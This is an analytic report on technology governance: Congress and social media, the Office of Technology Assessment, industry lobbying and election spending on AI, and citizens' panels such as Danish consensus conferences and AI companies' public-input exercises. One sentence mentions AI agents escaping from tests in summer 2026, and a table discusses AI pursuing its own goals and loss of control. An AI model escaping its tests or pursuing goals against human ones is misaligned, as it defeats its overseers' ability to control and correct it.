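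The main federal law on children's privacy online dates from 1998, years before Facebook existed, and covers only children under 13. Since the hearings began, Congress has passed a few narrow measures, including one on sex trafficking in 2018, one forcing the sale or ban of TikTok in 2024, and the Take It Down Act on intimate images. States have gone further, but federal judges have blocked several of their child-safety laws on free-speech grounds. The same pattern may be starting with AI. Newsweek reported that bills to protect minors who use AI were among those still in committee in December 2026.

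Attention had some effect even without new laws. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. On 17 September 2024, the day before a House committee was due to consider the Kids Online Safety Act, Instagram announced accounts with stricter default settings for teenagers. The timing suggests that the company wanted to influence the committee, though it also faced lawsuits from dozens of states. As with chatbots for minors, the effect of Congress is difficult to separate from that of the courts.

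Other countries show that Congress could have done more. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and in December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. Both acted long after social media had become part of teenagers' lives, so they now have to change established habits and businesses, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. It is too early to know whether either law has made young people safer.

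Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that AI differs from earlier "move fast and break things" eras because citizens are asking for restraint now. That may help, but public demand for child-safety rules was also strong in 2024. The Senate's vote shows that wide agreement can fail to produce a law if the leaders of one chamber don't schedule a vote.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

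Some people blame such failures on Congress's lack of technical knowledge. Congress once had a group of experts who worked for its committees, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972, and the office began work in 1974. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its staff consulted outside specialists and interest groups, then set out several policy options without recommending one. The office published about 750 reports.

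The office's 1983 report on lie detectors found little scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. The report helped by giving opponents of the tests a credible source, but unions and civil liberties groups were also campaigning against them. The office also studied acid rain in the early 1980s, but Congress didn't pass the Clean Air Act amendments until 1990. It already understood much of the science but was divided over which regions should pay.

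The office closed in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. It cost only about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports took too long, often a year or more, and duplicated work by other bodies, and some conservatives thought it favoured Democrats. It had also made enemies in the 1980s by doubting Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and conservative hostility to independent expertise. That explanation is too simple, since the House voted at one point to preserve the office's work, but it is fair to say that Republican leaders wanted it closed.

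Moran wants Congress to rebuild the office so that lawmakers can get advice from outside the industry. He writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which comes to about 357 lobbyists. An expert staff could help members question AI executives and judge safety tests. It would have to work much faster than the old office did, because a report on AI that takes a year may describe systems that are no longer in use.

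Better advice would have less effect on a bill that already has 91 votes in the Senate. The office was also easy to abolish, because few voters knew it existed and the members who used its reports could get by without them. Any new body would need protection from being abolished, perhaps several years of guaranteed funding, though a later Congress could cancel that.

### The historical cases compared

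| Case | Who took part | Timing | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | A mixed committee, scientists, MPs | Before laboratories could reach the limit | A 14-day limit since 1990 | A ban nearly passed in 1985 |
| Gene splicing | Scientists, and residents in Cambridge | Before any known accident | Precautions graded by risk | The danger may have been small |
| Weapons in orbit | Mainly two governments | Before either stationed any | A ban since 1967 | The weapons had limited military value |
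| Ozone layer | Scientists, consumers, companies, governments | After CFCs were in wide use | A phase-out | Companies had or could develop substitutes |
| Atomic energy law | Scientists, senators, the military | Within a year of Hiroshima | Civilian control, but an arms race | The White House had its own objections to military control |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 18 legislators and an agency | For 31 years from 1946 | Faster growth of weapons and reactors | The Cold War pushed the same way |
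| Early internet | Officials, engineers, companies | As business moved online | Light rules and a stable naming system | A privacy law might have done little harm |
| Social media | Legislators, whistleblowers, parents, companies | After billions had joined | Few federal laws, one very large fine | Stricter laws may not have reduced harm |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Experts and outside advisers | Often while Congress was debating | About 750 reports, then closure | Few laws can be traced to a report |

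Acting early did not guarantee a good result. Officials considered the internet early and chose rules that later lawmakers found hard to change, while governments took up the ozone layer late and succeeded. Wider participation did not reliably produce a law either. Two governments were enough to ban nuclear weapons from orbit, but the Kids Online Safety Act did not get through Congress despite support from parents, whistleblowers and nearly every senator.

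### The selection problem

All nine cases are well known, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample of what happens when politicians take up a new technology. Writers also choose cases that suit their argument. Harding, who wants the public to help govern AI, writes about IVF and space. Slotkin, who wants a joint committee, mentions atomic energy, and Baird, who wants a commission, mentions earlier commissions. Each comparison may be accurate, but a reader who sees only one will get a misleading idea of how often that approach works.

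Quiet failures are the easiest to miss, because a committee that holds two hearings and then moves on may leave historians nothing to write about. Suppose Congress takes up 100 technical problems and makes a lasting, useful rule for ten of them. If historians write one book about each of the ten successes and about only five of the 90 failures, two-thirds of the books will describe a success, though Congress succeeded only one time in ten.

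Successes can also be forgotten. If officials persuade a company to fix a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, there is no disaster to remember and there may be no public record. The famous cases could therefore make political attention look either more or less useful than it is, although abandoned hearings are probably much more common than disasters that officials prevented in secret.

A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. The Office of Technology Assessment's reports would be a good starting point, because they covered many subjects before anyone knew what Congress would do about them. Researchers could draw 100 of those reports at random and record, for the 20 years after each one, whether the law changed, what companies did and whether harm fell. The sample would still lean towards problems that members of Congress cared about, since their committees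 requested most of the reports, but it would include problems that Congress then ignored.

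## Who is heard on AI now, and whether it changes policy

Since the Office of Technology Assessment closed, members of Congress have gotten much of their technical advice from the people who come to see them. Records of hearings, meetings and spending show who comes to them about AI, but it is much harder to establish whether those people change what governments do.

### Witnesses in Congress

Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings into four groups.

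| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although "other" is slightly larger. That category covers civil society groups, non-profits and anyone else who doesn't fit, presumably including the bereaved parents who testified in September 2025. Trade associations are legally non-profits, so some "other" witnesses may also have spoken for companies.

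Academics' share of witnesses fell between the 115th Congress and 2025, but their number rose. The percentages for the 115th Congress are consistent with a total of 23 witnesses, including six academics and three people from industry. The 102 witnesses in 2025 included about 15 academics and 38 people from industry. The earlier shares are based on so few people that one more industry witness would have raised industry's share by almost four points.

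Industry's latest rise was ten points, the same size as academia's fall. It came as Republicans took control of the Senate as well as the House. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so the change may reflect the new chairs' preferences as much as pressure from companies.

### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums drew more criticism than the hearings did. The first, on 13 September 2023, had 22 guests. About half were current or former heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The other guests included the civil rights advocate Maya Wiley, the AI researcher Deborah Raji and Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO union federation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected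 that the public couldn't watch and that senators couldn't question the guests openly.

Some later forums had a wider range of opinion. The one on "doomsday scenarios" included Malo Bourgon, whose institute expects superintelligence to be lethal by default, and the AI scientist Andrew Ng, who thinks fears of extinction are overblown. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Janet Haven, who runs a social research institute, also took part.

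In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most questions of regulation to committees. Civil society groups replied with a "shadow report" accusing the senators of favouring industry. But the $32 billion figure came from a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission reported in 2021, two years before the forums, so if industry shaped this part of the roadmap, it did so well before the senators met its chief executives.

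### Ministers' meetings in Britain

Industry has a bigger advantage in private meetings with British ministers. lgonza and a co-author, who have ties to ControlAI and used the figures to show the competition it faced, counted 314 AI-related meetings at the technology department in official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. That is about five a week, and industry outnumbered other voices in them by 8.7 to 1. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, all the non-industry voices together had 28, and ControlAI had none.

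The ratio implies about 244 meetings with industry, so about 40 of the 314 seem to fall into neither group. Classifying roundtables or university spin-offs differently could change the ratio, but only a very different classification would bring 8.7 to 1 close to balance. The disclosures also leave out meetings with ministers' political advisers and with ordinary MPs, whom ControlAI was briefing.

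lgonza accepts that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence. The technology department also tries to attract investment, and a minister who wants a data centre has to talk to someone who might build one. A more useful count would separate meetings about investment from meetings about safety rules.

Access to ministers probably matters. By Andy Burnham's own account, talking to AI companies helped to make him more cautious about the technology.

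### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs. Meta's $5.9 million was the largest sum for any big technology company that quarter, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's Norwegian news item *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.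 Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as usual.

These totals don't show how much companies spend lobbying on AI risk. American companies have to list the subjects they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each, so money spent opposing safety testing looks the same as money spent lobbying about electricity permits. Companies also want different things. The 2026 elections show that not all of the money opposes regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

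### Two sides in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those linked to AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They belonged to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

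Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, more than $180 million. It counts donations to political groups linked to the industry, including groups that hide their donors, whether or not the groups had spent the money.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's frontier AI law who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries. Bores lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may not have gained a friendlier vote.

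After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Committees linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

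Money spent in safe seats can make a group look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs back candidates who are going to win anyway, then advertise their success rate. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, the day after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of that money came from crypto groups, so the count is only a rough guide to how AI groups did.

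White argues that much of crypto's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of becoming a target. If so, AI money could also influence policy without winning many elections. A legislator who watched $8 million go into defeating Bores might quietly drop a bill, leaving no record of why. Campaign Legal Center goes further, saying corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". But Congress has not passed the law Leading the Future most wanted, one overriding state AI rules. President Trump's order of December 2025 pursued the same goal. AI companies had given millions to his inauguration, but he had promised deregulation before he took their money.

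### Whether senators repeated what companies told them

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry's influence in what senators said at six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three ideas that companies put forward and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with the nation's values and interests. In Leach's view, these ideas made stronger regulation seem impossible or even un-American.

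The best example is a caveat that was lost between the two hearings. At the first, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, simply mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen, even though two of that day's witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for one.

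Other examples don't show executives influencing senators, because the senator spoke first. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker said it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally didn't testify until the third, in September. Senator Chris Coons also worried about Chinese AI at the first hearing, before either executive Leach quotes on foreign competition had appeared. Politicians and executives read the same newspapers, so they can share an idea without one getting it from the other.

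Leach also overstates industry's presence, describing the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counting ten of sixteen. There were 21 witnesses, and by the study's own list, eight of them worked for technology companies at the time. Adding Bengio and Gary Marcus, two academics with industry ties who both wanted much stricter rules, brings the total to ten. Eight out of 21 is 38%, about the same as industry's share of all witnesses in 2025.

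The companies also disagreed with one another. Altman wanted licences, while IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules only for particular uses of AI. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system. This could look like industry influence, but so could a proposal that followed IBM's approach. A researcher would have to compare what the senators said before and after the testimony to tell whether it changed their views, ideally using senators who had not heard it as a comparison group.

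### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff tested whether the public influences which AI topics members of Congress discuss. The data were 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 articles in The New York Times. Schiff sorted the posts and articles by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then used statistical models to see whether attention to a topic in one source predicted attention to it in the others.

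In weeks when the public posted unusually often about AI (one standard deviation more than normal), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than their average of 6.7, a rise of 22%. When Congress posted more than normal by a similar margin, the public posted only 2% more, which makes it more likely that the influence ran from the public to Congress. The rise in Congress was 20% for posts about innovation, 13% for ethics and about 4% for competition, though chance could explain the rise for ethics.

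Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence on how much Congress discusses the ethics of AI. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Members posted only about two messages a week on ethics, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and 13% is not very different from 20%. People who use the hashtag #AI also aren't typical citizens. Many probably work in technology or sell it, so some of the influence attributed to the public may be industry's.

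Over the three years, the share of AI posts about ethics rose from almost zero to about half among members of Congress, but only from 5% or 6% to 8% among the public. Something other than the public on Twitter must have drawn lawmakers' attention to ethics. Academics and civil society groups are good candidates, because they were publishing a lot about biased software at the time, and news coverage of AI ethics was also growing. Schiff warns against treating any of these patterns as proof of cause, and lawmakers can post about an issue without passing laws on it.

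### Risks that state committees left out

Many American states set up committees to study AI before legislating. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 that had published reports. They scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education, and found that the reports covered benefits more thoroughly. No report mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

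They then checked which risks appeared in the reports and in the 65 research documents behind the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks.

| Risk | Share of committee reports | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 50% | 17% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
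| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The committees mentioned fraud about as often as researchers did, but none of them raised the possibility that AI might pursue goals of its own, which is central to most accounts of loss of control. Cyberattacks and weapons came up in only two or three reports. (The study's text gives 13% for them instead of 16%.)

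Industry played a large part in some of this work. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found few unions or community groups taking part elsewhere, even though several reports called for wider participation.

The gravest risks are probably missing from the reports because governors and legislators had asked the committees about other things. Ten of the 18 wanted to improve government services with AI, and 11 wanted economic growth. Company influence is a weaker explanation, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about such risks in public while most of these committees were at work, and New Jersey's 11 academics could have raised them too. The comparison with the research documents is also uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because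 those documents set out to list risks.

Comparing whether committees with more industry participants mentioned fewer risks could test industry's role. With only 18 reports, the comparison would probably detect only a large difference.

### Texts that changed after lobbying

Successive drafts of a law are better evidence of influence than hearings, because they show what changed. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high-risk" under the AI Act, a label that would have brought strict duties. The text that the European Parliament approved that June did not treat them that way, but Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same thing, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. The Parliament also added separate duties for such models.

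Critics make a similar charge about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote it between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from around 1,000 participants. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the people leading the drafting, while civil society groups had less access. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess to a list of optional ones. Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list through the final version. If lobbying caused the change, it weakened the rules on a present harm while companies still had to assess the most speculative risk.

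California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of a company changing the text of an AI bill. In July 2024 Anthropic sent legislators a letter listing the changes it wanted. The next month they dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, acknowledged that the amendments reflected many of Anthropic's requests. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

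### Expertise or undue influence

Legislators may listen to companies because companies know the most. Stanford HAI gives this explanation for industry's growing share of witnesses, noting that private companies now release most frontier models. The explanation is reasonable, since when AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, the best-informed people worked for the companies running the tests.

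Knowledge doesn't explain every change, however. Anthropic's staff may know better than legislators whether a safety test works, but whether a state should be able to sue before anyone gets hurt is mainly a question of values. Microsoft's choice of witness also suggests that the Senate didn't invite it mainly for its technical knowledge. It sent its president, Brad Smith, who is a lawyer, while Nvidia sent Dally, its chief scientist.

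Political scientists can study who influences policy by comparing public comments on proposed rules with the final rules. In 2006 Jason and Susan Yackee did this for almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. That suggests a bias toward businesses, though businesses may also have sent better comments.

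A study of AI rules could deal with that objection by having independent specialists sort requests into technical corrections and preferences, without knowing who made them. Suppose companies and other groups each ask for 100 changes to a draft, and 50 of the companies' requests are corrections, compared with ten of the other groups'. If the drafters accept 60% of corrections and 20% of preferences, whoever sends them, companies will get 40 changes and the other groups 24, without any favouritism. But if the drafters accepted 40% of companies' preferences and 10% of everyone else's, better knowledge would be a poor explanation for that difference.

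The EU code would suit such a study because its drafts are public, but researchers would also need the comments each participant submitted.

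## Whether citizens' panels change decisions about technology

Most people never comment on a draft law or meet a minister, so politicians learn what the public thinks about AI mainly from opinion polls. By late 2026, American polls showed clear support for stricter rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of respondents wanted guardrails, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would make AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

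Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report similar results from an AP-NORC poll. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

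These answers give a legislator little idea of what to write in a bill. "Guardrails" could mean California's duty to publish a safety framework or Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence. The wording of a question also matters. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, 77% chose either slowing down or stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, whereas 64% told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says polls offer only broad indicators of how the public might judge particular proposals.

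People can also answer a poll without knowing much about the subject. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, in which using AI seemed to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Opinions also change, and Gallup found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

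A citizens' panel gives a small group of ordinary people time and help to study a question. It aims to produce a considered judgement, which is what people think once they have heard the evidence, the best opposing arguments and the drawbacks of each option.

### How a panel works and what can bias it

Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households. They then select volunteers who together match the population in age, sex, region and education. Most people ignore the letter, which can bias the panel. If half the population worries about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to volunteer, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried. Matching them by age and region won't correct this, but organisers can ask volunteers for their views on AI and balance the panel on those as well.

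Small panels can also be lopsided by chance. If the public is evenly split on a question, a panel of 12 has a 39% chance of starting with at least two-thirds of its members on the same side. For a panel of 150, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

Members next read briefings and hear from specialists. Whoever chooses the witnesses can influence the result, so organisers often ask people from opposing camps to approve the list. Balance is especially hard to define for loss of control over AI. Giving equal time to a scientist who fears extinction and one who dismisses it may misrepresent what most specialists think, but specialists don't agree on the right proportions. Members may also trust a confident witness over one who knows more.

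Panel members then discuss the evidence, usually in small groups with a trained facilitator to keep talkative members from dominating. Some panels vote on their recommendations, while others look for wording everyone can accept, which may be vague. Staff who help with drafting can also unintentionally soften a demand.

Finally, the authority that set up the panel responds to its recommendations. It can adopt only those it already liked. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* follows good practice principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One of those principles is that the authority should publicly commit in advance to respond.

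### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark has the longest record of using such panels on technology. Its parliament established a Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate and provide independent advice, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. The board held its first consensus conference in 1987. According to *The Danish consensus conference*, 12 to 16 people study a subject over two weekends, then question specialists, interest groups and policymakers at a public conference. They reach agreement through discussion, without a majority vote.

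The board held these conferences several months before parliament had to deal with a subject, according to *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia entry. The board also held them close to the people who would decide. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, records that the 13 members of a 1993 panel on infertility met in the parliament building.

The first panel opposed public funding for genetic engineering of animals, and the Danish parliament left such work out of its first biotechnology research programme. This is the most often cited sign of influence. But politicians may already have had the same doubts, and there was no similar parliament without a panel for comparison.

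Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied the effect on parliament more broadly. Joss surveyed and interviewed Danish MPs, whose own accounts are imperfect evidence, and used a poll to find out how many people had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that a panel can help elected representatives assess a technology but can't replace their own assessment, and that panels are more likely to be effective where they are connected to a strong and articulate civil society. Unions or campaign groups can keep pressing for a recommendation after the panel has ended.

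There is better evidence that the panels could handle difficult material. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a 2003 conference on using environmental economics in policymaking. The citizens made economists justify assumptions that the profession normally shares without discussion. Blok thinks the economists defended themselves poorly because they had not reflected on their own values. If a developer presented an acceptable level of risk as a purely technical finding, a panel on AI might similarly make the developer justify the assumptions behind it.

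The Danish board lost its state funding in 2011 and continued as a foundation. Like the Office of Technology Assessment in Washington, it had an international reputation but could not stop politicians from cutting its budget.

### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. An independent board ran it on a budget of about £500,000. The debate included roughly 675 public meetings, and around 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

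Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, so the debate attracted people who already had strong opinions. A representative survey at about that time found that only around a third of people opposed GM food and many were undecided. The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning about GM food and then met again. At first they were less hostile to it than the people who sent in forms. As they learned more, most became more worried about the risks, though they also saw more possible benefits.

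The government responded in March 2004, as it had promised. It rejected a general ban and said it would decide on each crop separately. It approved one kind of GM maize with conditions and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that scientists had tested in field trials. Those trials had found that growing the beet and rape harmed wildlife, and they seem to have influenced the decision more than the debate did. The trial results came out only in October 2003, so the public had debated GM crops without the evidence ministers used.

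Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents of GM crops therefore got most of what they wanted, but they can't attribute much of it to the debate, because European rules, supermarkets' refusal to stock GM food and the field trials also worked against the crops.

### What AI companies asked the public

Anthropic's 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project is the best documented of the companies' attempts. The company asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains how the researchers used the answers to train a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252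 votes on one another's statements. After removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, the researchers had 275 statements left.

Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is kept. A statement that 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support also has 86% support overall, but it scores only 0.59 and is dropped.

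This scoring protects a minority from rules it dislikes. It also favours principles that hardly anyone would dispute, such as being respectful, and filters out the harder questions that divide people. Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles to the model instead of asking participants to settle them.

About half of the ideas on the public's list also appeared on Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's list gave less biased answers than the comparison model on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, and did about as well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the principles.

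Participants didn't discuss the statements or hear from specialists, so this was closer to an interactive poll than to a citizens' panel. Huang and colleagues did not test whether anyone's views had changed. Anthropic later said that, because of this research, it had added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This changed a product, but the change was small and Anthropic alone decided to make it.

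OpenAI gave each of the ten teams in its 2023 programme $100,000 to try out ways of consulting the public. Several teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which is another reason not to treat a single poll as final. The grants did not commit OpenAI to adopting any team's results.

OpenAI later ran its own exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and they differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

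In an internal review, OpenAI then adopted some of the changes suggested by these disagreements, deferred others and rejected the rest. It had a fair reason not to adopt them all, because someone who judges a single answer may not consider what would happen if millions of people used the same freedom to produce political propaganda. But OpenAI didn't give participants a chance to discuss such trade-offs or ask them to approve the final wording. It also said it was least likely to adopt changes to the highest-level rules, which are set for its whole platform.

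Meta's forums came closer to real deliberation. After its 2022 forum on virtual reality, the company worked with Stanford University on another in 2023, about AI chatbots. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned specialists. Surveys before and after showed that opinions shifted on many of the proposals. Most participants accepted chatbots that seem human as long as users know they are talking to a machine. Meta chose the topics and made no binding promise to act on the results, and it is hard to trace any particular product decision to them.

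### Panels on AI for governments and summits

The best evidence that a panel on AI influenced a law comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It selected about 450 respondents to discuss online scams, including advertisements that use AI to fake celebrity endorsements. They met online in groups of about ten and broadly supported making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements. In July the legislature passed a law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers' identities and remove scams.

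The law passed only four months after the panel and closely matched what participants wanted. But the ministry that organised the panel was already working on the problem, scams were a major public grievance, and legislators might have passed something similar anyway. The panel probably helped most by showing that people would accept identity checks and did not see them as censorship. Audrey Tang, who was the minister in charge, now campaigns for citizens' assemblies, so Tang's enthusiasm is not independent evidence.

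Britain's People's Panel on AI had much less access to decision-makers. During the week of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, 11 people chosen by lot attended public events in London and wrote recommendations. Their recommendations included a global body for AI in which citizens would sit alongside governments and impartial specialists. Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, before the panel had finished, so the panel could not have affected the text. With so few members, any change in their views would reveal little about the public. The panel had some influence on research, since Public Voices in AI, a British project on public attitudes, later worked with its members.

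Manchester Metropolitan University recruited nine residents for a panel at AI roadshow events in Salford and Stockport and trained them for two days. In four sessions, the panel questioned companies and researchers who presented products or ideas. This could influence a product before its release, but the residents had no power to stop one. They were also not a random sample, because they had volunteered at the roadshow.

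Larger official panels have so far covered AI only as part of a wider subject. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) describes a European Union panel of about 150 people that spent three months discussing democracy, including technology. The panel finished on 21 November, and the European Commission says the recommendations will inform its work. It is too early to know whether they will change anything.

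Some campaigners want citizens to have a permanent role in international talks. Governments and other groups met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asked such bodies to create "docking points" where they would have to consider the results of public deliberation. The proposal follows the model of a citizens' track on climate change that began at the COP30 summit, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). By September the campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

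Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose a bolder plan, a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that the US and China would both prefer a shared slowdown to a race but don't trust each other to keep to it. The assembly could help reassure each side.

Whether this could work depends on what the two governments want. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each country should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same, and a trusted assembly might raise its confidence past that. But if racing while the other slows down is worth 12, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and reassurance won't help. An assembly would also depend on inspectors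 for its facts, and its Chinese members might not be free to criticise their government.

| Exercise | People | Did their views change? | Did a decision change? | Who could ignore the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 | Not measured | One principle added later | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Varied by team | Often | None clearly traceable | OpenAI |
| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | About 1,500 | Yes, on many proposals | None clearly traceable | Meta |
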